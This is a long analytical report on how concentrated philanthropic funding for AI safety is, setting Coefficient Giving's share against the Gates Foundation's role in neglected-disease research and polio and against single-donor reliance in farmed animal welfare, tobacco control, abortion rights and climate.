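The share then rose for three years, to what Impact Global Health calls its highest level since 2015. At first it rose because other foundations cut their giving faster than the Gates Foundation did. Their combined giving fell from $209M in 2020 to $154M in 2023, even though the 2023 figure is in dollars that buy slightly less. Open Philanthropy's contribution fell by about 90% over those years, although preliminary data pointed to a large recovery from 2024.

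In 2023 the Gates Foundation also increased its giving by $125M, almost all of that year's growth in philanthropic funding. About half of the increase went to tuberculosis, and much of that was for M72, a vaccine the foundation's research institute is developing. Gates and Wellcome had reduced their spending on other neglected diseases over the previous two years. In a field with one dominant foundation, a single vaccine trial can therefore noticeably change both the philanthropic total and how it is divided among diseases.

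Even this series is somewhat uncertain. Policy Cures Research originally reported the foundation's 2021 funding as $665M in 2021 dollars. The next edition gives $664M in 2022 dollars, although adjusting for 8% inflation should have raised it to about $718M, so the underlying figure was apparently revised down by about 7%. Using the original figure would raise the foundation's 2021 share by only about one percentage point.

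The field as a whole has become more concentrated. The NIH and the Gates Foundation together provided 53% of all money in 2018 and 62% in 2023. With companies treated as one funder, the field's HHI rose from 0.21 to 0.25 over the same period. This is partly because other large funders reduced their funding. For example, Britain's foreign ministry gave $140M in 2020 and $42M in 2023, and company spending is well below its 2018 peak.

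Impact Global Health added the 2024 data to its online portal in November 2025. *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026), a brief by the global health nonprofit PATH working with Impact Global Health, reports that total funding fell by nearly $97M in 2024, the third annual fall in a row. Swissinfo, citing the portal, puts company spending at $623M, down from $824M in 2018. Neither source lists the Gates Foundation separately, so 2023 is the latest year for the shares given here. The foundation probably still dominated philanthropic funding in 2024. Even if it had accounted for the entire fall, with all other funders giving the same as in 2023, its share of philanthropy would have been about 81%. If other foundations' giving had stayed the same, it would have had to cut its own by about four-fifths to lose its majority.

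### Differences between diseases

A figure for the whole field hides large differences between its parts. The table compares several areas, counting public, philanthropic and company money together.

| Area | Year | Total | Largest funder | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on several diseases at once | 2022 | $631M | Gates Foundation, 20% | 0.10 |
| HIV/AIDS | 2022 | $1,352M | NIH, about 70% | at least 0.49 |
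| Leptospirosis | 2023 | $2.4M | ICMR, about 60% | 0.52 |
| Scabies | 2023 | $1.6M | Medicines Development for Global Health, 82% | 0.70 |
| Yaws | 2023 | under $0.02M | German Research Foundation, 100% | 1.00 |

Research on several diseases at once includes technologies with many uses, such as new ways of making vaccines, and general support for research organisations. It is the least concentrated area in the table, with an effective number of nearly ten funders. The Gates Foundation is the largest funder there too, but the European Commission (17%) and the NIH (13%) are not far behind.

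HIV/AIDS receives more research money than any other neglected disease, but most of it comes from one public agency. The NIH provided 70% of the total in 2022, or about $945M, an estimate based on its cut of $98M (9.4%) that year. Its share of HIV funding was almost as large as the Gates Foundation's share of philanthropic funding for neglected diseases as a whole. The foundation is less important for HIV research than for tuberculosis research, where it provided about 27% of all funding in 2023.

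Concentration is harder to judge in the smallest fields. Only two funders reported any scabies research in 2023. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council gave $0.3M for basic research, and Medicines Development for Global Health gave $1.3M for Phase II trials of moxidectin, an existing drug that may also work against scabies. The resulting HHI of 0.70 is almost the same as that of neglected-disease philanthropy as a whole, which involves nearly 600 times as much money.

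Funding for scabies research may be less concentrated than it appears, because two of the six funders that reported in 2022 supplied no data for 2023. Medicines Development for Global Health's share of the money more than doubled from about a third in 2022. Part of that increase was real, because the organization spent more on its trials while the Australian council spent less.

It is also unclear whose money paid for the trials. Medicines Development for Global Health is a nonprofit drug company based in Australia, and Devpolicy Blog's *A not-for-profit medicine development model to address global health inequities* (2026) names it among the organisations hit by American aid cuts in 2025. It paid for 82% of scabies research, but the money could have originally come from another donor.

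Yaws research had one funder, the German Research Foundation. It supported a project led by a research centre in Kumasi, Ghana, on whether monkeys and apes carry the disease and could pass it to people. The project received $106,000 between 2018 and 2024, less than $20,000 a year. The previous edition of the survey had recorded no yaws funding for 2022, although the project was already under way. In a field this small, one overlooked grant can determine whether the survey shows one funder or none. A field can also lose its only funder. Research on trachoma, an eye infection, had one remaining funder in 2022, which gave nothing in 2023.

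A small field can also have many funders. Buruli ulcer, a disease that destroys skin and soft tissue, received $1.5M in 2023, almost the same as scabies, but the money came from ten funders. The European Commission gave $342,000 for very early work on a vaccine, and Britain's Medical Research Council gave $328,000 for basic research, each a little over a fifth of the total. The NIH gave $62,000 after two years of giving nothing. Companies contributed nothing for the third year in a row. More than two-thirds of the total went to basic research.

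## Making the figures comparable

The figures for the two fields come from different years, and their sources differ greatly in quality, but both sets list total philanthropic funding by grantmaker.

| Measure | AI safety, 2025 | Neglected-disease research, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic total | $566M | $929M |
| Largest funder | Coefficient Giving, $409M | Gates Foundation, $775M |
| Second funder | Longview, $60M | Wellcome, about $109M |
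| Largest divided by second | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Top share | 72% | 83% |
| Share of everyone below the top two | 17% | 5% |
| HHI | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Effective number of funders | 1.8 | 1.4 |

AI safety philanthropy was the less concentrated of the two fields, by both top share and HHI. The largest funder gave about seven times as much as the second largest in both, so the difference comes almost entirely from the share given by smaller funders. In the Gates Foundation's field, funders below the top two gave only 5% of the money. If the same had been true in AI safety, Coefficient's share would have been 83%, equal to the Gates Foundation's.

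The ranking therefore depends on about $97M from six AI safety funders. The largest, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave $35M. Spain's La Caixa, the third-largest foundation in neglected diseases, gave about $13M, although that field receives much more philanthropic money. Some of the $97M is poorly documented, but removing the least documented entry, AISTOF's $15M, raises Coefficient's share only to 74%.

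### The break-even

Governments and companies spent $3,241M on neglected-disease research in 2023, about three and a half times as much as philanthropy. Including their money cuts the Gates Foundation's share from 83% of philanthropic funding to 18.6% of all funding. Coefficient's $409M would be the same share of all AI safety spending only if the total were about $2,200M.

409 ÷ 0.186 = 2,199

Philanthropy supplied $566M of that $2,199M, so governments and companies would have to supply the rest, about $1.6B a year. Coefficient's own, narrower count of $351M in 2025 commitments lowers this break-even to about $1.4B. If Coefficient gives $1,000M in 2026, as Manifund expects, the break-even would rise to about $3.5B.

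Coefficient would stop being a dominant funder long before that. Its share of the 2025 total would fall below half if governments and companies spent more than $252M.

### What governments spend

Britain's public spending is the best documented. The science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) £66M in the 2025/26 financial year and £60M in each of the next four, to maintain its current operations. DSIT says these figures are only a guide. The £66M is worth about $89M at $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by the conversion in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

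The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It received $10M in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would give it $20M a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100M. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, but based on the budget figures it is eight or nine times.

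Together the two institutes account for about $99M. Adding that to the philanthropic total lowers Coefficient's share to 61%.

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems act as intended. In February 2026 it had over £27M ($36M) for some 60 projects, including £5.6M from OpenAI, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Adding the whole £27M would count some money twice. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences among the project's backers, and both are already in Manifund's table. Some of the rest may come from AISI's own budget. Even if the whole £27M were added to a single year, Coefficient's share would be 58%.

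Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification, or mathematically proving that software meets its specification. ARIA's budget for all subjects in 2025/26 was £184M, or about $247M. Coefficient's share would still have been 45% if we counted the two institutes and ARIA's entire budget as AI safety funding, which certainly overstates ARIA's contribution.

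Other American agencies also fund some AI safety work, as do the European Union, Canada and other governments. If all of these and ARIA together spend $100M a year, which is a guess, public spending would be about $199M and Coefficient's share would be 53%.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120M ($161M) for AISI but gave no timeframe. If AISI spent it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise from £60M to £100M. The announcement came too late to change the 2026 figures much.

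### What companies might spend

Public money is far less than $1.6B, so the rest would have to come from AI companies, whose spending on safety is the least certain part of the total.

Policy Cures Research's *G-FINDER* has a standard method for drug companies. Each company reports the number of staff on relevant programmes, their salaries and the direct costs of the projects. The survey team then compares those costs with what other companies report and queries any that look too high. Outsiders can only guess at the equivalent figures for AI safety. For example, if we assume that AI companies together employ 500 people on safety and that each costs $1M a year, including computing power, the companies would spend $500M a year.

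The size of the companies gives a rough check. The AZB's *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package* reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had more than $12B of operating expenses last year. The outlet doesn't name its source, so the figure is useful only for scale. After counting the $99M from the two institutes, about $1.5B more is needed to reach the break-even. To supply all of this, Anthropic would have to devote about an eighth of its operating expenses to safety. Three companies of the same size would each have to devote about 4%.

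| Money added to the philanthropic total for 2025 | Whole-field total | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $566M | 72% |
| AISI and CAISI, $99M | $665M | 61% |
| The same, plus a guessed $100M from other public bodies | $765M | 53% |
| The same, plus a guessed $500M from companies | $1,265M | 32% |
| The same, but with $1,000M from companies | $1,765M | 23% |
| Break-even with the Gates Foundation, $1,633M | $2,199M | 18.6% |

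If the total already includes the two institutes' published budgets, another $153M from any government or company would end Coefficient's majority. That is only 1.3% of Anthropic's reported expenses, so Coefficient is very probably not a dominant funder of the whole field when the companies' own safety work is counted. Nobody can say with confidence whether its share is closer to 50% or 20%.

A stricter rule about which company work counts would lower the company total and raise Coefficient's share. G-FINDER's market test, for instance, rules out dengue vaccines, according to Policy Cures Research's *Introduction to the G-FINDER project*. An equally strict survey of AI safety would omit much of what companies do to make chatbots follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, since they need that work to sell their products. It might still include research on whether future systems could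 deceive their developers.

Even if Coefficient's share fell to 18.6%, the two fields would have very different funders. The largest funder of neglected-disease research is a public agency, the NIH, whereas most of the extra AI safety money would come from the companies whose products need checking. The HHI would also depend on how many companies contributed. If one company supplied the missing $1.5B, the HHI would be about 0.52, almost as high as for AI safety philanthropy alone. If three companies split it equally, the HHI would be about 0.20.

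### When the whole-field total fits

The argument for using the whole-field total has three premises:

1. A field depends on a funder to the extent that work would stop if the funder left.
2. Governments and companies pay for the same kinds of work as philanthropy.
3. Their money could support the people who now live on philanthropic grants, or pay others to do the work as well.

If all three hold, leaving out governments and companies makes the field look more dependent on its largest foundation than it is.

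The premise that philanthropists and other funders support the same kinds of work holds for much of AI safety. AISI tests new models before their release, as some nonprofits do. The Alignment Project pays for research in cryptography, game theory and other subjects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. A philanthropic fund could easily have chosen the same projects.

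The third premise is much weaker, because most of this money isn't open to outsiders. A nonprofit researcher who loses a grant can't apply for the money Anthropic spends on its own staff. The researcher could take a job there, but that wouldn't save the nonprofit's work. In neglected diseases, by contrast, Impact Global Health found that 76% of all spending in 2023, or $3,176M, went to outside organisations, while the rest stayed inside the agencies and companies that provided it.

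Counting only funding open to outsiders changes the result considerably. The Gates Foundation gave at most 24% of such funding for neglected diseases. For AI safety, the known public sources are the Alignment Project and AISI's Challenge Fund, a £5M grant programme described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. If both had spent all their money in 2025, adding it to the philanthropic total would leave Coefficient with 67%. Other government and company grants would lower that share, but they would have to total about $1.1B a year to bring it down to 24%.

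### When the philanthropic total fits

The argument for leaving out governments and companies also has three premises:

1. They won't pay for some AI safety work, because it criticises them or has no use for them.
2. The people who do that work couldn't take their money without losing independence.
3. Such work makes up a large part of what philanthropy pays for.

The first two are easy for a group that investigates AI companies to accept. OpenAI does pay for outside research through the Alignment Project, and Business Today reports that OpenAI says its money doesn't influence which projects the fund selects. This is plausible, since AISI runs the selection. But an investigation of OpenAI's conduct might threaten its business in a way that research on the mathematics of alignment doesn't.

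The third premise is the most doubtful. Coefficient counted $351M of its 2025 commitments as technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Governments could, in principle, fund most technical research of this kind. They fund little of it now, but AISI's extra £120M suggests that they might fund more. The philanthropic total describes researchers' funding options today better than the options they might have in five years.

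If Coefficient closed, the government-funded laboratories AISI and CAISI would keep their budgets and go on testing models. According to Transformer, recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Leaving such laboratories out of the total would exaggerate how much of the world's model testing depends on Coefficient.

But a state laboratory can't fully replace an independent one. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The centre can still inform officials, but it can't warn the public as a nonprofit evaluator could. Its $10M therefore belongs in a total for all testing, but arguably not in a total for testing that informs the public. Excluding it changes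 Coefficient's share by only about one percentage point, though excluding a laboratory with AISI's budget would change the share much more.

A group that campaigns for strict laws on AI companies currently depends almost entirely on philanthropy. Governments often restrict the use of grants for lobbying, and money from OpenAI or Anthropic would make the group's criticism hard to trust. Public money isn't impossible, since some governments support consumer or environmental groups that criticise industry. But the £66M that Britain spends on AISI doesn't give the group another funder to approach.

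The philanthropic total fits the campaigners better, but it doesn't allow a comparison with people who campaign on neglected diseases. G-FINDER excludes advocacy, so the Gates Foundation's 83% share doesn't describe the funding options of people who campaign for better tuberculosis treatment.

For university and nonprofit researchers, the funding open to outsiders is a better basis for comparison than either total. The whole-field total is suited to questions about how much work is done across the field.

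### The remaining mismatches

Manifund and G-FINDER measure philanthropy somewhat differently. The differences could raise or lower the top share, and some are large enough to matter.

Unrecorded small donors probably inflate the top funder's share more in AI safety than in the G-FINDER data, because the G-FINDER survey goes to over 900 organisations in about 60 countries, while Manifund's table has 2025 figures for only eight funders. Counting each additional $10M of missing gifts from other donors would lower Coefficient's share by a little over one percentage point.

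**Unpublished grants.** Any AI safety grants that Coefficient didn't publish would make its share too low, by about half a percentage point for each $10M. To match the Gates Foundation's 83%, it would have had to make about $380M of unpublished AI safety grants in 2025. That would bring its AI safety giving to nearly $800M, out of just over $1bn for all its causes, which is hard to believe given how much it also spends on global health and other work. Unpublished grants by other funders would make Coefficient's share too high. G-FINDER reduces both errors by asking funders and recipients about the same payments and contacting them when their answers differ.

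The AI safety total includes work that G-FINDER would exclude, such as advocacy and general training. Excluding it could raise or lower Coefficient's share, depending on whether Coefficient spends a larger or smaller part of its money on research than other funders do. In 2024 its technical safety team gave $46M, or 27% of the $168M that Coefficient committed to AI safety. The other three funders with known giving that year gave about $77M. If they had spent half of it on research, Coefficient's share of research funding would have been about 54%, compared with 69% of all funding. If they had spent 27%, its share of research funding would also have been 69%. The 54% could easily be too low, because the technical team's grants may leave out research that other Coefficient teams paid for.

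**Money passed between grantmakers.** When one grantmaker funds another, the same money can be counted twice. This makes Coefficient's share look too small, but the known duplication for 2025 is tiny. It could grow as BlueDot spends its grant from Coefficient. But even if all of BlueDot's expected $11M in 2026 came from Coefficient, removing the duplicate would raise Coefficient's share by only 0.3 percentage points.

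**Commitments or payments.** G-FINDER counts money that funders have already paid out, while Coefficient's figures are mostly commitments, including multi-year grants. If Coefficient had spread every grant from 2024 and 2025 evenly over two years, it would have paid out about $289M in 2025, which is half of that year's $409M plus half of the $168M from 2024. Its share would then be 65% rather than 72%, assuming the other funders paid everything within the year. This correction is rough because the 2024 figure leaves out some types of grant, but it may well be the largest on the list.

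The gap between the fields is about ten percentage points when each share is averaged over several years, and eleven when only the latest year for each is used. The Gates Foundation's share averaged 80% from 2013 to 2023 and was 83% in 2023. Coefficient's share was about 70% across the combined 2023 to 2025 estimates for named AI safety funders. Including Manifund's forecast for 2026 would lower Coefficient's average to 59%, because so much of the four-year total falls in 2026.

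Most of the larger corrections would lower Coefficient's share, so AI safety philanthropy is probably still less concentrated than neglected-disease philanthropy. The gap may be wider than the table shows.

### What a survey of AI safety would have to fix

A survey like G-FINDER could settle much of this if its designers set the rules before seeing the results. The hardest choice would be what to count as AI safety, and the British budget of October 2026 shows how much the total can depend on it. *Budget Bytes*, from the technology trade body techUK, puts the government's new AI security spending at more than £415M, of which only £120M is for AISI. The rest pays for biosecurity and for defences against hackers, some of which use AI as a tool without making AI itself safer. Professional Security's *Budget comments* also mentions £40M for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents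 in which AI agents go rogue, and there is a much stronger case for counting that as AI safety.

An AI safety survey could set rules for what to count under each kind of risk and activity, as G-FINDER does for diseases and products. It should report research, policy, advocacy and training separately, so that readers can remove advocacy and training to match G-FINDER, or look at advocacy alone. Broad grants would need their own category. Policy Cures Research says general support for organisations working on several health problems has always been under 10% of G-FINDER's total. In AI safety, Coefficient's GCR Opportunities Fund, which covers several risks, accounts for 21% of Coefficient's 2025 figure.

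For companies, the survey would need a written test that separates safety research from ordinary product development. It would also need a rule for computing power and free access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200M in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, about three times AISI's budget for 2025/26. G-FINDER excludes gifts in kind because their value is hard to establish. An AI safety survey that did the same would leave out these credits, and might therefore miss a large part of what companies contribute. If the survey did include credits, it should value them at what they cost the company to provide, which may be far below the list price.

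Companies might also refuse to take part. Combined totals like G-FINDER's hide each company's spending less well when a few companies account for most of it. If only two AI companies reported, each could subtract its own spending from the total and learn the other's. The survey might have to publish ranges instead, which would make the HHI less precise.

Grantmakers should report payments and commitments separately, and name the original donor as well as the organisation that chose the grant. A donor who wants privacy could be identified by a code, so the survey team could still recognise that donor's money in several funds. Recipients should report what they received, which would expose unpublished grants and double counting. The survey team should also mark which government and company money is open to outside applicants.

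Finally, the designers would need to separate growth in participation from growth in funding. Policy Cures Research warns that G-FINDER's first year is the least comparable with the others, because participation rose sharply in the second. A new AI safety survey would probably have the same problem. Its early editions should include participation-adjusted figures, as G-FINDER's do, or Coefficient's share could appear to fall just because more small donors had responded.

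## Other fields that lean on one large funder

Coefficient Giving provides a smaller share of AI safety philanthropy than the Gates Foundation does of philanthropy for neglected-disease research, but one comparison isn't enough to establish what is normal. Several other causes are known for relying on a single donor, including farmed animal welfare, tobacco control, abortion rights and polio eradication. Climate change, by contrast, has many large donors.

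| Field | Largest funder | Share | Total used | Year | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Coefficient Giving | 72% | Philanthropic, $566M | 2025 | Fair: rough figures for each funder |
| Neglected-disease research | Gates Foundation | 83% | Philanthropic, $929M | 2023 | Good: annual survey |
| Polio eradication | Gates Foundation | about 85% | Philanthropic, $619M | 2024 | Good: the programme's own accounts |
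| Polio eradication | Gates Foundation | 50% | Whole programme, $1,096M | 2024 | Good: the programme's own accounts |
| Farmed animal advocacy, broad definition | Coefficient Giving | about 25% | All advocacy spending | Undated | Weak: the funder's own estimate |
| Farmed animal advocacy, narrow definition | Coefficient Giving | 50–67% | Spending by selected groups | Undated | Weak: the funder's own estimate |
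| Tobacco control in poorer countries | Bloomberg Philanthropies | No defensible share | – | – | Poor: one funder's spending, no total |
| Abortion and contraception in the US | Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation | No defensible share | – | – | Poor: purpose of grants unclear, no total |
| Nuclear security | MacArthur Foundation, until it withdrew | No share used | – | – | – |
| Climate change mitigation | Unclear | Almost certainly under 50% | Philanthropic, $11.7–18.4B | 2024 | Good for foundation giving, rough for individuals |
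| Research on reflecting sunlight | Unclear | No defensible share | – | – | – |

### Farmed animals, where the main donor is the same

Farmed animal welfare is the closest comparison because Coefficient leads the funding there too, mostly with money from Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient's own staff have estimated its share at about a quarter of worldwide spending on farmed animal advocacy, counting vegan campaigns and work on meat substitutes. They put it at half to two-thirds among groups they consider evidence-based or close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. These rough estimates date from before another large donor, the Navigation Fund, started giving, so Coefficient's share may have fallen since.

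Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024* gives a better figure for the total, $259.6M spent annually by 211 organisations in 50 countries, about 30% more than in 2021. A quarter of that would be $65M. If that $65M made up half to two-thirds of the narrower group's money, the group would spend only $97M to $130M a year. Coefficient may have had a somewhat different total in mind, so these amounts indicate only the rough scale.

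Coefficient's 72% share in AI safety is best compared with its 50–67% share of farmed animal advocacy under the narrow definition, because Manifund's table of AI safety funders also mostly covers an established group who know each other and support similar organisations. On that comparison, AI safety is still more concentrated, though perhaps by only five percentage points. Using the 25% figure instead would make AI safety look about three times as concentrated.

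If the field were defined as all animal welfare, Coefficient's $65M would be less than 1% of donations. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, 95% of animal welfare donations support charities for dogs and cats, and only 3%, about $260M a year, helps farm animals, which implies a total of about $8.7B. But the broader definition wouldn't make a campaign against battery cages any less dependent on Coefficient, since people who donate to dog shelters are unlikely to fund it.

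Farmed animal spending is also concentrated among recipients. This is separate from concentration among funders, since a field could have a few large recipients and thousands of donors, or the reverse. Stray Dog Institute found that about 17 organisations, or 8%, had expenses over $5M and accounted for 63% of all spending. They averaged nearly $10M each, while the other 194 or so averaged about $0.5M.

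Smaller parts of the field have very little money. Animal Advocacy Africa's *Past Funding to Africa* estimates that farmed animal work in Africa received $1.5M to $3M in 2022. Its list of major funders includes Animal Charity Evaluators, Effective Altruism Funds and The Humane League's Open Wing Alliance. These organisations pass on money raised from others, so they may not be independent sources of funding.

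A single new donor could also become the field's largest funder. *The $120 Million Question*, a post on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum, argues that the four largest funds in what it calls effective animal advocacy could absorb about $120M of new money in a year. If one donor gave all of it and nothing else changed, that donor would supply 32% of the field's spending, and Coefficient's share would fall from a quarter to 17%.

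Coefficient Giving's influence may exceed its share of the money. Farmers Weekly's *Silicon Valley cash shapes UK animal welfare agenda* points out that Coefficient also advises other wealthy donors, so its disclosed grants may understate its role in British policy. Farmers Weekly is a trade magazine for farmers, many of whom would have to pay for stricter welfare rules, but the point is fair. It also applies to AI safety, where Coefficient advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts. Tables of funders don't count those donors' grants as Coefficient's.

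### Polio, where a foundation sits beside governments

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) began its campaign in 1988. Its partners include the World Health Organization (WHO), UNICEF, the Gates Foundation and the service club Rotary International. The GPEI publishes each donor's contributions by year since 2006 and by longer periods before that. This makes polio the best-documented case here after neglected-disease research.

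The Gates Foundation gave the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) $546M in 2024, or 49.8% of the $1,096M in total contributions, according to GPEI's *Contributions to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, 1985-2024* (2025). That share, down from 52% in 2023, fell just short of making the foundation a dominant funder of the whole programme.

The Gates Foundation's share depends on which donor gets credit for its matching money. The accounts list $151M from Rotary, but the Gates Foundation adds two dollars to every dollar Rotary raises, so about $100M of that came from Gates. GPEI lists the matching money under both donors but counts it only once in the total. If Rotary gets the credit, the Gates Foundation's share falls to 41%. The higher figure, which credits Gates, better measures how much the program depends on the foundation.

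The Gates Foundation gave about 85% of GPEI's philanthropic funding in 2024. Private and non-governmental donors gave $619M in total, after GPEI removed the overlaps. Of that, Rotary raised about $50M itself, the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi gave $24M, Gates Philanthropic Partners (a sister charity of the foundation) gave $16M, and other donors gave about $2M. The remainder, roughly $526M, came from the Gates Foundation. The foundation's own line is $20M higher, apparently because GPEI counts some of that money elsewhere. The philanthropic HHI is about 0.73 and the effective number of funders is 1.4, almost the same as in neglected-disease research.

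The crown prince is also the president of the United Arab Emirates, and counting his gifts as government money would raise the Gates Foundation's share of philanthropic funding to about 88%.

Government contributions make the programme considerably less dependent on a single funder. Across the whole programme, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is about 0.29, equivalent to roughly 3.5 equal-sized funders. AI safety has no comparable group of governments paying into a shared budget alongside its main foundation.

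Two features of the accounts could have distorted the 2024 share, but neither matters much. The first is a loan from the European Investment Bank, which agreed to pay the programme €500M up front for 2024 to 2026. The European Commission and the Gates Foundation will repay it. The accounts show $371M from the bank in 2024 and $173M from the Commission, which implies that about $198M of the Gates Foundation's $546M was the bank's advance. Without the loan, the foundation's share would have been 48%.

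Counting American spending outside GPEI's shared budget makes a slightly larger difference, lowering the Gates Foundation's 2023 share from 52% to 45%. GPEI's total includes only the American money that WHO and UNICEF spend. Health Policy Watch's *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap* (2025) reports that this money came to about $117M in 2023, while another $148M went to American government laboratories and other work outside the shared budget.

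The same article puts the foundation's share over the programme's lifetime at 40%, but GPEI's accounts show $6.2B of $21.8B, or 28%. All private and non-governmental donors together gave 39.6%, so the article may have attributed the whole group's share to the foundation, its largest member.

The Gates Foundation was a minor donor to polio for many years.

| Year | Gates Foundation | Programme total | Gates Foundation's share |
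|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $23M | $715M | 3% |
| 2012 | $297M | $1,167M | 25% |
| 2016 | $362M | $986M | 37% |
| 2020 | $373M | $769M | 49% |
| 2022 | $539M | $950M | 57% |
| 2024 | $546M | $1,096M | 50% |

Part of the rise is due to bookkeeping. Since 2013 GPEI has left out what India spends on its own polio campaign, which was $241M in 2012. Without that money, the foundation's 2012 share would have been 32% instead of 25%. The rest came from larger Gates grants and smaller government ones. Britain, for example, gave $178M in 2013 and $18M in 2024.

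Governments may well continue to withdraw funding. Hanan Balkhy, a WHO regional director, told WHO's executive board that the loss of American support would cost the programme $133M a year. Subtracting that amount from the 2024 total would raise the Gates Foundation's share from 50% to 57%, even with no increase in its own giving.

Recent pledges are more concentrated than past payments. At an event in Abu Dhabi in December 2025, the Gates Foundation pledged $1,200M of the $1,865.5M total, or 64%, according to GPEI's *Investing in Humanity* (2025). Crediting Rotary with the matching money, as before, would lower that to 48%. Health Policy Watch's *$1.9 Billion in Pledges to Polio Eradication by Gates and Other Donors* (2025) describes the $1,200M as a new commitment, but the foundation had already announced a third of it, so only $800M was new.

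Pledges made at a single event are a poor guide to a whole budget because some donors pledge at other times. Saudi Arabia had pledged $500M and Canada Can$151M before the Abu Dhabi event. The Gates Foundation's pledge averages $300M a year over four years, well below what GPEI recorded from it in 2024, so its share of pledges could rise while its annual giving falls. GPEI's *Donors & Financing* reports that $440M of the $6.9B budget for 2022 to 2029 still has no donor.

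The Gates Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* lists $749M for polio in 2025. Dividing that figure by GPEI's total would produce a meaningless share, because GPEI's total is for a different year and the foundation's figure may include research or other work outside GPEI's budget.

### Tobacco control and the missing total

Michael Bloomberg, the founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, has put about $1.6B into fighting tobacco use worldwide since 2005, Devex reports. His foundation, Bloomberg Philanthropies, supports tobacco taxes, graphic warnings on packets and public awareness campaigns in more than 110 low- and middle-income countries.

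In February 2023 Bloomberg Philanthropies committed another $420M over four years, according to its *Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use*. It set aside $280M for low- and middle-income countries and $140M for reducing e-cigarette use among American teenagers. The money for poorer countries comes to $70M a year, or little more than $600,000 per country if the foundation spread it evenly.

This can't be turned into a defensible share without a reliable total for what other outside donors give to the same countries. The foundation is a dominant funder only if those donors together give less than $70M a year. At least one other large foundation is active. The Gates Foundation's *Tobacco Control* describes a programme to prevent people in low- and middle-income countries from taking up smoking or vaping, with particular concern about Africa.

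Filter, a critic of Bloomberg's work, puts government spending on tobacco control at well over $2B a year in *Will New Bloomberg Funds Spread Vape Bans in Low-Income Countries?*, which makes the $70M less than 3.5% of the money worldwide. But that compares spending in poorer countries with spending everywhere, and richer governments probably account for much of the $2B. Health ministries in poorer countries can't apply for the money that richer governments spend on their own smokers.

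Filter, a magazine sympathetic to vaping as a substitute for smoking, reports fears that the money will push poorer countries towards policies against their own interests, but also calls it "meager" next to government spending. Both can be right, because in a country that spends almost nothing on tobacco policy, a small foreign grant could pay for most of the staff who draft the law. The funder's share of worldwide spending wouldn't show that influence.

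### Abortion and contraception, where the main funder keeps quiet

Warren Buffett set up a foundation in 1964 and later renamed it the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation, after his first wife. When she died in 2004, nearly all of her estate of almost $3B went to the foundation, according to Fortune (2022).

Inside Philanthropy's *Susie Buffett Plays a Critical Role in the Family's Giving* calls the foundation the largest source of private money for protecting abortion rights in the United States. That ranking doesn't tell us its share of the funding, because the largest of thirty nearly equal foundations would give little more than 3% of the total. Calculating the share properly would require giving figures for many other funders, including the Packard and Hewlett foundations, which Inside Philanthropy's *Vanguard Defenders* names among those with a long record in the field.

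The foundation's own contribution is hard to determine because it discloses little publicly. Inside Philanthropy's *A Quiet Giant, the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation Gives Big* reported that its website covered only scholarships in Nebraska. Yet the foundation gave away $624M in 2018, more than the Ford Foundation.

Private foundations in the United States must file tax returns that list their grants, which makes their total giving public. The OECD's *Susan T. Buffett Foundation* uses those returns to estimate the foundation's international giving. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, using the grants database Candid, puts the foundation's donations at $8.4B. Both report that the money goes mainly to reproductive health care.

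The returns don't show how much of the money went to abortion and contraception in the United States. A general grant to a clinic network could pay for abortions, contraception, cancer screening or rent, and some large recipients work in several countries. Fortune cites a Mother Jones investigation that attributed more than $1.5B of the foundation's grants from 2001 to 2014 to abortion causes, an average of at least $107M a year. The $624M for 2018 covers everything, including the scholarships. The foundation's funding for abortion and contraception in the United States could therefore be anywhere from about $100M to over $500M in a recent year, and calculating its share of the field would also require a total for the other foundations.

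An adequate estimate would require sorting every foundation's grants by the same rule, as G-FINDER does for diseases. Until someone does this, the evidence supports the phrase "the largest private funder" but not a precise percentage.

Buffett has also given heavily to the Gates Foundation, so if funding is counted by original donor, part of the money for polio, neglected diseases and abortion rights comes from him.

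### Climate change, where one funder would struggle to dominate

Foundations and individuals gave between $11.7B and $18.4B to limit climate change in 2024, according to *Funding trends 2026* (2026) by ClimateWorks, a nonprofit that advises climate donors and makes grants. That range is 21 to 33 times Manifund's total for AI safety in 2025.

The range for climate philanthropy is wide because gifts from individuals are hard to trace. In a conversation published by the Packard Foundation, Helen Mountford of ClimateWorks said that $6B came from foundations, so individuals must have given the other $5.7B to $12.4B. That $6.7B uncertainty is nearly twelve times as large as all recorded AI safety philanthropy.

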